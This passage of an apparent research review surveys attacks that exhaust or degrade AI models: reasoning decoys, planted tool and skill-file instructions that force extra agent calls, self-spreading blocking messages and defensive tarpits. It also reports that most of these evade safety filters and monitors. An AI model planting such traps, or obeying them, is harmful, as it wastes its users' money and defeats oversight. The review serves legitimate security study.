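| OverThink, Kumar and colleagues | A way to place text that the victim will read | Nine models from 2024–25 in the main test, later Claude Fable 5 and others (2026) | 1.4 to 46 times the reasoning tokens | Mostly |
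| ThinkTrap, Li and colleagues | Queries to the victim | Eight models available in mid-2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20-token prompts that reach a 4,096-token limit, and up to 100 times the delay on a test server | No separate question to answer |
| Hierarchical genetic attack, Wang and colleagues | Queries to the victim or a substitute | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Thinking, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 1.3 to 25 times the average output | The problems were logically broken |
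| ReasoningBomb, Liu and colleagues | An open model to train against, then only prompts | Ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 (2025) | An average of 17,096 output tokens from 60-token puzzles | No separate question to answer |

The table is not a ranking. Two of the papers tested each other's methods, and each found its own far more effective. Kumar and colleagues found that ReasoningBomb lengthened o1's reasoning by a factor of only 1.12, while their own attack, OverThink, lengthened it by a factor of 14.6. Liu and colleagues found that OverThink's decoys produced about 6 output tokens per input token, while their own ReasoningBomb puzzles produced 287. Different test settings probably explain much of this disagreement. Kumar and colleagues placed each attack inside a document accompanying a user's question, whereas a ReasoningBomb puzzle is meant to be the whole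 request.

The headline figures also use different measures. Wang and colleagues report a 26.1-fold increase for DeepSeek-R1 on competition maths, based on its longest responses, which grew from 467 tokens to 12,206 under attack. Its average response grew by a similar ratio, from 355 tokens to 8,817. But the same method made o3's average output on those problems only 3.9 times as long, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's average output on simple word problems only 1.3 times as long.

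OverThink's effect on accuracy also varies more than its headline claim suggests. The largest drop was on murder mysteries, where Claude 3.7 fell from 80% to 66%, or seven more mistakes in about 50 stories. On a task about assigning people to teams, o1 rose from 56% to 64%. Most other changes were small and went in both directions.

### From a multiple to an amplification factor

These multiples compare a victim's work under attack with its normal work, not with the sender's, so they are not amplification factors.

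OverThink's best-known result is on SQuAD, a set of easy questions about short passages. Adding a 330-token decoy to the passage raised o1's reasoning from its usual 160 tokens to 7,440, or 46 times as much. That is about 22 extra reasoning tokens for each decoy token, and the ratio is almost the same on two harder sets of questions.

| Questions put to o1 | Normal reasoning tokens | With a decoy | Multiple | Amplification factor |
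|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, short passages | 160 | 7,440 | 46 | 22 |
| FreshQA, long articles | 570 | 7,150 | 13 | 20 |
| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 | 19 |

The decoy adds about the same number of tokens to the victim's thinking wherever it appears, but the multiple varies with how much the victim would have thought anyway. A player in a serious match would probably be thinking hard already, so its multiple might be closer to 6 than to 46, but each decoy would still use up around 7,000 of its tokens. About fourteen decoys would use up a budget of 100,000 tokens for the whole game, and the sender could write them all in fewer than 5,000 tokens.

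ReasoningBomb's ratio of 287 is already close to an amplification factor, since the attacker sends only the puzzle. But the ratio counts only the puzzle's text and omits the reasoning that the attacker, itself a reasoning model, generates before writing it. A player could avoid doing this reasoning during a match by preparing the puzzles beforehand.

Ordinary hard problems also make models produce long outputs. In the same experiments, questions from a 2024 American mathematics competition drew 11,926 tokens on average, or about 97 for every token of input. A contestant that poses a difficult but fair problem gets about a third of ReasoningBomb's amplification without any search. In a contest where players set each other problems, it would be hard to distinguish fair difficulty from a degradation strategy.

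### Results on newer models

Kumar and colleagues argue that newer models are more vulnerable. On FreshQA, o3-mini and GPT-5 both normally used about 560 reasoning tokens. With a decoy, o3-mini (January 2025) used 2,180 and GPT-5 (August 2025) used 3,610. Token use under attack rose similarly across Anthropic's models, from 1,710 for Claude 3.7 to 3,900 for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026).

The evidence for a trend is weak. The comparison between the two Claude models counts tokens used under attack, so the difference may partly reflect the newer model reasoning more about everything. Any trend also depends on the starting point, since the older o1 used 7,150 tokens on the same questions, about twice as many as GPT-5.

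A general-purpose decoy still worked on Fable 5, a leading model, in mid-2026. In response to Liu and colleagues' shortest puzzles, GPT-5 produced 9,746 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 19,015 and Gemini 3 produced 20,930. None of the five papers tests GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4.

Kumar and colleagues also tried decoys on coding agents, which read and write files as they work. When the decoy was in a skill file, a set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, the agents reasoned for longer. OpenCode running Kimi K2.6 went from 722 reasoning tokens to 9,175, Codex with GPT-5.4 from 186 to 795, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 from 225 to 622. All three agents' code still passed every test.

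Kumar and colleagues conclude from these figures that Claude Code resisted the attack best. But the figures leave out the extra files the agents wrote to solve the decoys, which appear in the output count instead. With a poisoned skill file, Claude Code's output grew 4.2 times and Codex's 3.7 times, so Claude Code did slightly worse on this measure. It did better when the decoy was in a README file or in the code. Long chains of tool calls can make an agent waste much more compute.

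Images had a smaller effect. In a test with 15 altered pictures, irrelevant visual details made Sonnet 5's reasoning 1.5 times as long, GPT-5's 2.2 times and Kimi K2.6's 2.7 times.

### What a competitor could use

A player in a match can usually send its rival moves or messages, but can't inspect the rival's weights or interfere with its training. It therefore can't use sponge poisoning, and it can use the Excessive Reasoning Attack or the gradient-based sponge search only if the rival runs a model whose weights are public.

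A player could instead develop an attack on a public model and hope that it works on the rival's. When Si and colleagues tested this, suffixes tuned on the Qwen version raised o3-mini's total output from 386 tokens to 982, but those tuned on the Llama version slightly shortened the output of the full DeepSeek-R1. The suffixes seemed to transfer better between models that split text into tokens in the same way.

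ThinkTrap doesn't need access to a model's weights, but it has to search for effective prompts in advance. With a search budget of 10,000 tokens, Li and colleagues found prompts that made four of their eight models write up to the 4,096-token limit, and 100,000 tokens were enough for the rest. The examples they priced cost between 2 and 44 cents. A player that knew which commercial model its rival used could easily pay for the search before the match, but a player that guessed wrong would gain little. Prompts tuned on one Llama model mostly produced fewer than 800 tokens on other Llama models and on unrelated ones, though they worked better on models trained on the same DeepSeek data.

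Attacks that rely on meaning transfer better between models. Wang and colleagues evolved broken problems on Qwen3-14B, a small open model, and then sent them to larger models. On simple word problems, average output grew 3.6-fold for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.1-fold for o3. Decoys that Kumar and colleagues tuned on o1 lengthened DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, slightly more than decoys tuned on DeepSeek-R1 itself. An attacker using these methods wouldn't need to know exactly which model it faced.

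The attack still depends on the victim working on the text. An attacker can't insert a decoy if the interface allows only fixed moves, as in Ananda Kumar's card game. In a debate, each side has to read and answer the other's claims, so a long calculation with many checkable steps could be a legitimate part of an argument. But a debater's instructions might lead it to ignore an irrelevant problem, and these experiments didn't test that.

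A player can often time its rival's replies, even though it can't count the rival's hidden reasoning tokens. It could use those times to learn which messages slow the rival down, then send more like them.

### How well filters work

Kumar and colleagues tested the decoys against three filters that look for harmful requests (Llama Guard, Lakera and GA Guard), and none flagged the attack. Each decoy is a harmless exercise, so these filters have little to detect.

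Liu and colleagues built a filter to detect these attacks. It tested for unnatural text and used GPT-4o to flag requests that seemed designed to cause excessive reasoning. The filter let through every ordinary question and competition problem. It caught all the prompts from two older attacks that use gibberish or very long instructions, but only 10% of the OverThink decoys and 0.2% of ReasoningBomb's puzzles. Adding a check of the first 2,000 tokens of the victim's response raised the detection rate for ReasoningBomb's puzzles to only 1.6%.

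Paraphrasing the incoming text worked better. Kumar and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each document before the victim model read it. In a test where a general-purpose decoy had raised reasoning from 540 tokens to 3,710, paraphrasing cut it to 250. With decoys written to fit the document's subject, the victim still used about 820 reasoning tokens, some 280 more than without an attack. On these numbers, paraphrasing removed most of the extra reasoning, although Kumar and colleagues call the common defences largely ineffective. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy, from 60% without an attack to between 40% and 50%.

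They also had GPT-4o remove everything irrelevant to the user's question. This eliminated the extra reasoning from the woven-in decoys but halved accuracy to 30%, because the filter removed useful facts along with the decoys. With general-purpose decoys, the reasoning stayed about six times as long, and the victim answered none of the questions correctly.

Both methods use compute of their own. A player that paraphrases every message has to generate roughly as many tokens as it receives, so an opponent could make it use more compute by writing more. In a debate, a paraphrase might also lose a detail that the opponent's argument depends on.

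### How well length limits work

A limit on output caps the damage from each message even if the attack goes undetected, but it has to be low to matter. If a 60-token puzzle makes the victim reach a limit of 4,096 tokens, the victim still generates about 68 tokens for every token it received.

Liu and colleagues simulated a server that handles requests in order of arrival, where one request in ten is an attack. The table shows how much the number of ordinary requests served per minute fell and how much of the server's computing time the attacks took.

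| Limit on each response | Fall in ordinary requests served | Computing time used by attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 28.5% | 27.4% |
| 8,000 tokens | 34.1% | 43.0% |
| 16,000 tokens | 44.7% | 57.2% |
| 32,000 tokens | 49.8% | 64.3% |

The strictest limit more than halved the attackers' share of the computing time, but it would also cut off honest answers to hard problems. Li and colleagues found a harsher trade-off on a small server with four consumer graphics cards that received ten attack prompts a minute. A limit of 256 tokens per response still allowed a severe slowdown. Lowering it to 128 prevented this, but few people would want a model limited to about a hundred words per response.

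Li and colleagues also tried to stop repetitive responses, but this failed after several dozen attack prompts because the long responses repeated ideas more than exact phrases. A fairer schedule protected the server much better. It gave each request a fixed number of tokens, for example 1,024, and then moved it to the back of the queue. This made long legitimate requests slower, and several attackers working together could still fill the queue.

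A limit must also apply to the right stage. Gu and colleagues distinguish a cap on the work that enters a compute-intensive stage from a cap on the results that leave it. For a reasoning model, a word limit on the final answer caps only the results, not the reasoning that comes before. In Si and colleagues' main test, the Llama model's answers shrank from 266 tokens to 160 while its reasoning more than tripled, so a monitor that measured only the answers would have recorded a drop in length.

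Kumar and colleagues suggest setting a task's reasoning budget using only the parts of the input that the user controls, so that a decoy in someone else's text can't raise it. A player could similarly fix its reasoning budget for a move before reading the rival's message. Decoys in the message then couldn't make it reason longer, but it would have no extra time for the occasional message that deserves long thought.

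## Traps that make an agent waste steps and money

The single-response attacks in the previous section could do only limited damage because the model's output limit capped the length of its answer. An agent works in steps, often dozens per task. It calls a tool, such as a search engine or a file reader, reads the result and decides what to do next. Each step is a new call to the model, which normally processes the whole history again. A trap can therefore raise an agent's costs by adding text to its history, making it take more steps, or both.

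### Why each step costs more than the last

Suppose an agent starts with a prompt of P tokens and every step adds T tokens to its history. Its nth call reads P + (n − 1) × T tokens, so over N calls it reads a total of

N × P + T × N × (N − 1) / 2

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. In the table below, P is 2,000 and T is 1,000. The table uses GPT-6 Astra's input prices, with repeated text charged either at the full price or at the cached rate, which is one tenth of the full price. It omits the cost of what the agent writes.

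| Calls | Input tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65,000 | $0.65 | $0.16 |
| 20 | 230,000 | $2.30 | $0.42 |
| 40 | 860,000 | $8.60 | $1.23 |
| 80 | 3,320,000 | $33.20 | $4.05 |

Going from 10 calls to 80 multiplies the steps by 8, the tokens by 51 and the bill with caching by 25. Caching cuts the price of rereading old text to a tenth, but that cost still grows quadratically with the number of calls, and at 80 calls it makes up 80% of the bill.

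Coding agents show the same pattern in practice. SyFI TraceLab analysed a public pool of 665,453 steps by Claude and Codex agents. At July 2026 prices, rereading cached text accounted for 58.6% of the cost, new input for 30.5% and output for 11.0%, although output costs the most per token. The median session cost $0.79, but the average was $11.80. One session in a hundred cost $209 or more, and a trap is meant to make an ordinary session that expensive.

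### A tool that keeps asking for another call

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for messages between an agent and the servers that run its tools. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, turned ordinary MCP servers into traps by changing only text that the agent reads. The altered text described the job as still in progress and instructed the agent to make another call, with a long stretch of filler in each one. After a set number of calls, the server returned the correct result. A search program tried small wording changes and kept those that made models comply most reliably.

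The researchers tested six models on 464 tasks from two benchmarks, ToolBench and BFCL. These are the results on BFCL:

| Model | Output tokens per task | With the trap | Multiple | Correct without the trap | Trapped and still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 87 | 57,255 | 658 | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 157 | 68,464 | 436 | 95.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 195 | 77,052 | 395 | 100.0% | 93.9% |
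| GLM-4.5-Air | 389 | 67,656 | 174 | 88.8% | 83.3% |
| Seed-32B | 950 | 90,298 | 95 | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 770 | 67,585 | 88 | 98.5% | 82.7% |

The paper's headline result is a 658-fold increase in cost per query, measured in output tokens. The figure is so high in large part because Mistral Large's normal answers are very short. With the trap, Mistral produced the fewest tokens of the six models. Seed produced 58% more, but that was only 95 times its normal output.

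The attack took about six calls per task, at roughly 10,000 output tokens each. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, 60,000 output tokens cost $3. An agent that kept all this text in its history would also read about 210,000 more input tokens in later calls, which would cost another $2.10 before caching. The 658-fold figure doesn't include these input tokens.

Most tasks still ended in a correct answer. The last column counts only runs in which the trap worked and the answer was right, so it is a lower bound on accuracy. Zhou and colleagues describe success as close to normal. That description fits four of the models better than it fits Qwen and Llama-DeepSeek, which show gaps of 16 and 19 points. Correct answers help an attacker run up a bill unnoticed, and monitors that looked for unsafe or suspicious behaviour flagged fewer than 3% of the trapped runs. In a match, the wasted tokens would matter only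 if the budget or time limit were tight.

The researchers then capped the tokens per session and the number of tool calls. This limited the maximum loss, but the attack still worked on most models even under tight caps, because it used as much of the allowance as it could. Similarly, a fixed budget for a match would limit how much money a player's owner could lose, but an attack could still use up that budget and leave the player unable to continue.

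These experiments used simulated tools that returned placeholder data, and each task needed only one tool. None of the six models was among the strongest in 2026.

### Text that the victim pays for again and again

A tool can also raise an agent's costs without making it write anything. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies denial-of-wallet attacks, in which an attacker runs up the victim's bill. In most of its tests, the attacker controls only what an approved tool returns, not the user's request or the agent's software.

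In a small test of this mechanism, an agent fetched a document in three pages, and the researchers attached 400 tokens of padding to some of the results. When only the first page had padding, each of the next three calls read about 404 extra tokens. When all three pages had it, the excess grew from 404 to 812 to 1,214 tokens, so 1,200 tokens of padding added 2,430 tokens of reading within four calls. Removing the padding before the next call eliminated the excess, and the agent completed the task in every session. The test had only eight sessions, two with unusable token counts, but the growth closely matches the formula above.

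The researchers also ran 243 sessions with six families of models. In the most extreme attack, the agent read 14,293 times as many tokens as its first call contained. This ratio doesn't compare an attacked session with a normal one, and even without an attack, the agent in the example above reaches 1,660 after 80 calls.

The 69 attack sessions with known prices cost $0.82 on average and $3.40 at most, while none of nine normal sessions cost more than $0.025. However, the normal sessions involved a different task, and the attacks could also make a session longer. When Zhang and colleagues compared sessions of four turns each, the plainest attack raised the cost by 25% with one provider and 31% with another. An attack that began with small returns and enlarged them later didn't noticeably raise the cost.

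Most of the damage therefore depends on keeping the agent running, and a blatant trap can fail to do that. On Llama 3.3, all nine sessions with the most blatant attack ended within two turns, after the agent had read an average of 23 times as much input as in its first call. With the attack that started small, it read 386 times as much.

An agent could protect itself by deleting old tool results, but it may need them later. When tasks depended on earlier results, agents that deleted them succeeded in 2 of 12 cases with each provider. Agents that kept short summaries succeeded in 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other. In a separate set of tasks, keeping the full text made sessions 21% to 36% more expensive than deleting or summarising it. A debater or game player would face the same choice, since it can't safely forget what its opponent has said.

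Zhang and colleagues describe Clawdrain, an attack that hides in a skill file for the OpenClaw agent. With a commercial model behind the agent, it multiplied token use by six or seven. This is much less than the 658-fold increase in *Beyond Max Tokens*, but the test was closer to real use.

### A blocking message that spreads

Agents often work in teams and pass each other messages, so a trap for one can reach the others. In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) designed a message to spread this way. An agent that follows it outputs the same message again, so its next step starts from the same place. It also sends the message to its neighbours, which do the same. An agent counts as blocked once it only repeats this response.

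The researchers planted the message in one randomly chosen agent and measured the share of the team that it blocked, averaged over ten trials. In teams of ten that shared one chat, that share ranged from 30% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 92% with GPT-4o mini. In networks where agents could talk only to certain neighbours, the message blocked between 57% and 98% of the team. It worked best in a star-shaped network, where all messages pass through a central agent, and blocked at least 92% of the team there after about four turns.

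Zhou and colleagues compared CORBA with a simple injected order to repeat the last action and tell others to do the same. In the restricted networks, the simple order blocked only 32% to 82%. But in the shared chats, it beat CORBA in every test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the more elaborate message isn't always better.

In a contest between teams, a single message of this kind could stop many agents, and a larger team could lose more of them. An opponent would first have to get the message into the team through an ordinary move or reply, whereas the researchers inserted it directly. The models they used are now old, and they measured only the share of agents blocked and the speed of the spread, not how many tokens the blocked agents consumed.

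### Tarpits and endless tasks

Defenders have begun to set traps for hostile AI agents. Their experiments come closer to contests, because the two sides have opposing goals.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese built an early example, Mantis, in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024). It runs fake, vulnerable-looking services on the machine it protects. When an agent breaks into one, hidden text in the reply sends it to a tarpit, a fake file system in which every folder contains more folders with promising names.

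Three agents, running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attacked three deliberately easy targets with a limit of 30 rounds. Without a defence, they succeeded in 134 of 150 attempts. With the tarpit, they succeeded in 5, and in 143 they were still inside it when they ran out of rounds.

Mantis could make the attack more expensive by listing more folders at each level, which lengthened every reply without changing the number of calls much. The cost also depended on how the agent handled its memory. The agent that put recent results back into each prompt cost the most to run, the one that summarised its history cost less, and the one that cut off long prompts cost the least.

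Xing, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Your Token Is Gone*, apply the idea to automated scammers. Their system, TokenTrap, answers a suspected scam agent with harmless requests that lead to endless work. They designed a version for each of three kinds of scam system and reported that it used 568 to 2,487 times as many tokens as a normal reply. That comparison sets 50 rounds of conversation against a single reply of 536 tokens. They also tried a generic request to continue, repeated for 50 rounds:

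| Simulated scam system | Tokens with TokenTrap | Tokens with a generic request |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that revises its own work | 1,333,546 | 1,310,624 |
| A supervisor with workers and an auditor | 866,520 | 1,297,106 |
| Three equal agents that must agree | 304,447 | 1,317,531 |

The generic request used about as many tokens as the specialised tasks, or more, because it sent the whole growing transcript again each time. Keeping the conversation going therefore explains most of the headline figures. The specialised tasks added few or no tokens, though they took longer to run.

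The specialised tasks kept going because of a rule that nobody could satisfy. When Xing and colleagues replaced an auditor that always rejected the work with one that accepted partial progress, use fell from about 920,000 tokens to 8,200. But the auditor was a role inside the simulated scam system, and a real defender can't choose the roles in a scammer's software. The full tests also used only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and no real scam agents.

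The task centred on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture. The simulated workers could keep calculating examples that fit it, but no number of examples would prove it, so the auditor always had a reason to reject their work.

### Context Bombs and stronger models

In *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), Tracebit, which sells deception tools to security teams, tested its own method on much newer models. The method, called Context Bombs, is a set of nine traps, including misleading documents, slow services, and encrypted files meant to get an agent to try cracking them.

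In Tracebit's 773 runs, seven models started with limited access to a simulated company account on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. They had two hours to reach any of nine objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining privileges. Each model had about ten runs per condition. While building the test range, Tracebit found that agents recognised its fake AWS accounts and completed attacks that the scoring code missed. It now starts each run in a fresh environment and compares each model with its own control runs.

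With all nine traps in place, the average number of objectives reached per run fell from 2.48 to 0.23. Runs that reached at least one objective fell from 70 of 71 to 13 of 70. For the six models with complete cost records, spending per objective rose 23-fold, from $1.33 to $31.10.

Wasted spending explains only a small part of that rise. The traps made an average run 1.6 to 3.9 times as expensive, depending on the model, and the rest of the increase came from runs that achieved less. Many of those failures had little to do with exhausted compute. A fake security report that labelled real targets as tripwires alone cut successful runs from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40 for GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek. Some agents believed the report and stopped early.

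The encrypted files are a clearer case of a degradation strategy. GLM 5.3 reached an objective in all ten runs with or without them, but took an average of 31 minutes with the files and 4 without them.

With all the traps combined, OpenAI's Astra reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs, Anthropic's Opus in 3 and GLM in 2. The other four models failed in all 40 of their runs. Tracebit reports that more capable models are harder to deceive, and that Astra reached its first objective sooner with the fake report than without it. Ten runs per model are too few to show a difference between Opus and GLM, so the evidence that more capable models resist the traps better comes mainly from Astra.

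Astra succeeded, but the traps raised its average run time from 9 minutes to 81 and its average cost from $5.55 to $21.77, and they lowered the average number of objectives it completed from 2.4 to 1.1. Whether a strong model escapes may therefore depend on the time limit. After five minutes, none of the 70 runs with combined traps had reached an objective, compared with 41 of 71 normal runs, so under a five-minute limit Astra would have scored zero like the others.

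### What a trap costs the side that sets it

Tracebit's traps are fixed, so they use no tokens while the attacker works through them. In a match between two language models, a rival that had to write the trap as it played would pay for those tokens. Writing the 39,000 tokens that the agent receives in the 40-call example above would cost the rival $1.95 at GPT-6 Astra's output price. Reading them, along with the original prompt, would cost the victim $8.60 without caching and $1.23 with it, so with caching the rival would spend more than the victim. If the rival kept the full transcript too, it would also have to reread its own padding.

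A trap is more likely to be worth setting if a simple program can produce it, as with Mantis's folders, or if it makes the victim generate text, as in *Beyond Max Tokens*. It also has to be somewhere the victim will look. The defenders in these experiments controlled much or all of the environment the attacker explored, while a player in most games controls only its own moves. A hacking contest in which each side runs a server for the other to attack would be closer to these experiments. None of them gave two agents equal budgets and let both set traps, so they don't show whether an agent does better spending its budget on traps or on its own play.

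## Long inputs that make a model reason worse

The traps in the previous section used up an agent's tokens. Added text can also make a model's answers worse, often long before the context window is full, so a player may gain from padding an exchange even if its rival doesn't run out of tokens.

A long input can make a model reason worse in four ways. The model may fail to find the passage it needs. It may find the passage but lose accuracy because irrelevant text interferes. Length may do harm by itself, even if nothing in the added text is distracting. Or the software around the model may have removed the passage by cutting off or summarising the early part of the exchange. These causes overlap, and researchers disagree about how much harm length does by itself.

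### Finding the right passage

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) showed that models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long input. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested three newer models on inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens and found the same pattern in all of them. The strongest models have improved a great deal. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test that hides eight items in 512,000 to a million tokens of text, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

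What the added text contains can matter more than how much there is. A model weighs earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, which gives each token a score s. The share of attention that goes to the evidence, the passage containing the answer, is

a = e^(s_evidence) / (e^(s_evidence) + Σ e^(s_other))

where the sum covers all the other tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evidence contributes 1 to this formula and each token of filler contributes a millionth. Then 30,000 tokens of filler add only 0.03, and the evidence keeps 97% of the attention. Three near-copies of the evidence that contribute 0.9 each would cut its share to 27%.

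*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested five small open models on finding a secret code in a long input. Each input contained a sentence giving the code of, for example, "the river", and the model had to supply that code. With 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, one Qwen model was right at least 96% of the time. When sentences of the same form as the one giving the code replaced the filler, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

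Most of the damage came from sentences that gave the river a different code. In inputs of 2,048 tokens, one such sentence typically cut the probability of the correct code to about a quarter of its normal value, and six or more cut it to about a thirtieth. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since nothing in the input marks either code as correct. But the model did worse than guessing between two codes, which would only halve the probability.

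The same applies to reasoning tasks. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) found that look-alike distractors hurt most when they suggested a competing operation or rule. They did not cause this harm when names in the question identified the right chain of facts. Some of the largest drops in performance came from presenting a problem's steps out of order. An opponent could therefore do more harm with a few conflicting or badly ordered statements than with pages of padding.

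### Interference after the model finds it

A model can find the relevant input and still answer wrongly. *Back to the Question* (2026) gave models several images and a question about one of them. Adding five irrelevant images cut Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on one set of questions from 70.7% to 36.4%, although it still picked out the relevant image more than 81% of the time. Removing the other images after a correct choice fully restored its accuracy. Replacing the irrelevant images with plain black ones of the same size eliminated most of the loss. The researchers attribute about 76% of the loss to the content of the extra images, which leaves about a quarter for length.

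A single irrelevant sentence can interfere too. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked older open models to complete "The capital of Germany is". In their example, adding a sentence about computers performing simulations lowered the model's score for "Berlin" by 2.3, while adding a false statement that the capital was Munich lowered it by 2.6.

The researchers traced part of the effect to a few attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. These heads shifted some of their attention to the irrelevant sentence and passed on less information from the question. Blocking about ten heads per model from reading the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks. A player could protect its own model this way only if it had access to the weights.

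### Whether length alone does harm

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule out failed searches and distraction as the reasons long inputs make a model less accurate. They split short problems into evidence and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the two. In a separate run, they had the model recite the evidence and question, and counted any wrong character as a failure. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B recited 97% of the problems correctly with or without the essays, but its accuracy in answering them fell from 63% to 39% when the essays were added.

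They then made the added text less and less distracting. First they replaced the essays with whitespace. Next they moved the whitespace to the start, so the evidence came right before the question. In a third version they masked the added tokens, which hid them from attention but kept the distance between the evidence and the question. The table shows how many percentage points Llama lost at 30,000 added tokens.

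| Task | Accuracy without added text | Essays | Whitespace in between | Whitespace first | Masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 96% | 85 | 48 | 20 | 50 |
| School maths | 88% | 12 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| MMLU | 63% | 24 | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Writing code | 57% | 48 | 32 | 18 | 50 |

On MMLU, the loss was almost the same in every version, as expected if length were the cause. On the addition task, most of the loss disappeared without the essays and with the evidence next to the question, so content and distance mattered more there.

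The paper reports drops of 13.9% to 85%. The upper figure is an 85-point loss on the addition task, where retrieval wasn't perfect, since word-for-word recitation also fell by 17 points. Mistral 7B is a clearer case of reasoning getting worse with retrieval nearly intact, because it lost 66 points on the same task while its recitation score fell by only one. The basis of the lower figure is unclear. The smallest loss with 30,000 tokens of essays was 12.3 points, or about 14% of the starting score, so the lower figure may be a relative drop, while the upper one is in percentage points.

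Liu disputes the controls. Masking leaves a long gap in the token numbering that never occurs in training. In Liu's retrieval test, masking 32,000 tokens of filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible didn't lower it at all. On MMLU, 4,096 tokens of whitespace lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while the same amount of neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%. Some of the "length alone" effect may therefore come from strange inputs. Liu didn't test MMLU with more than 4,096 tokens of visible neutral text, so the effect of length on reasoning remains unsettled.

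Larger commercial models lost less. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths and 1 on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 on school maths. The results for Claude are hard to interpret because the paper prints identical figures for two different tasks.

Longer tasks are often harder too, which makes the effect of length look larger than it is. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), coding agents' average score fell from 83.4% to 23.1% as the number of dependent repairs rose from one to eight, while the typical prompt more than doubled in length. But scores also fell as repairs increased among runs with prompts of similar length, and they kept falling after prompts had almost stopped growing.

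### Shorter reasoning and fewer checks

The decoys in an earlier section made models reason for longer, but text that contains no problem to solve can make them reason less. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put long extracts from Shakespeare's plays in front of 400 olympiad-level maths problems. All five models reasoned less and made more mistakes.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy with Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens with Shakespeare |
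|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |

Shorter reasoning is sometimes just more efficient. The largest cut in reasoning, 74%, came from a different test, in which Gemini answered a science question after an unrelated exchange. Its accuracy barely changed, from 89.6% to 88.7%. On the same science questions, Shakespeare text cut gpt-oss-120b's reasoning by 66% and lowered its accuracy from 78.3% to 57.6%.

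The researchers ran two models 50 times on each of 30 maths problems, with and without the added text. The added text reduced accuracy mainly on the medium and hard problems. This is bad for a contestant, because hard questions are more likely than easy ones to decide a contest.

Most of the missing reasoning was checking. With Shakespeare in the input, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer 12% sooner, but the reasoning after that point shrank by 36%. To test whether the added text caused this, the researchers took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. The model ended its reasoning within 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no added text and in 46% with 16,000 added tokens. The added text also raised the model's confidence in identical reasoning, increasing how often it gave its own partial solutions the highest confidence rating from 62% to 90%.

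### Giving up before the window is full

Agents that search for information fill their context with failed attempts. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four large open models with context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. As a search grew longer, the models more often gave up or offered a wrong answer while admitting uncertainty, well before their context windows were full. On a set of difficult web searches, 53% of Qwen3.5-397B's attempts and 58% of GLM-4.7's ended this way. This also happened on questions that the same model usually got right.

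Length and unproductive steps both seemed to contribute. Among GLM-4.7's searches of similar length, those with more unproductive steps were generally more likely to end this way. Longer searches were also generally more likely to do so than shorter ones with a similar share of unproductive steps. An opponent that plants plausible dead ends might therefore do more damage than one that only adds text, though the experiment did not include an opponent.

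Newer models can stop early too. In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) gave models long lists of scientific papers and their references, and asked whether a chain of citations connected two of the papers. When the connecting chain was 16 or 32 papers long, GPT-5.6 models did no better than guessing, mostly because they answered "no", even though the input contained every fact they needed. Changing the kind of irrelevant text or raising the reasoning setting did not reliably change the results.

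### Early material that drops out

A model can also lose facts outright in a long exchange. Some software cuts off the oldest messages, and some uses compaction, in which a model replaces the history with a summary and continues from there. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the risk with an agent that records coin tosses. A summary of fixed size can't hold an unlimited sequence of results, so the agent will eventually fail if it has to recall a particular toss. Later compactions summarise earlier summaries and lose more.

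An opponent can make a player lose information from its transcript sooner by sending longer messages. If the player's software compacts the transcript into a summary whenever it reaches 24,000 tokens, longer messages trigger compaction sooner and more often. The opponent doesn't control what the summary omits, but it writes much of the text being summarized, which can leave less room for everything else.

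### Padding a shared transcript

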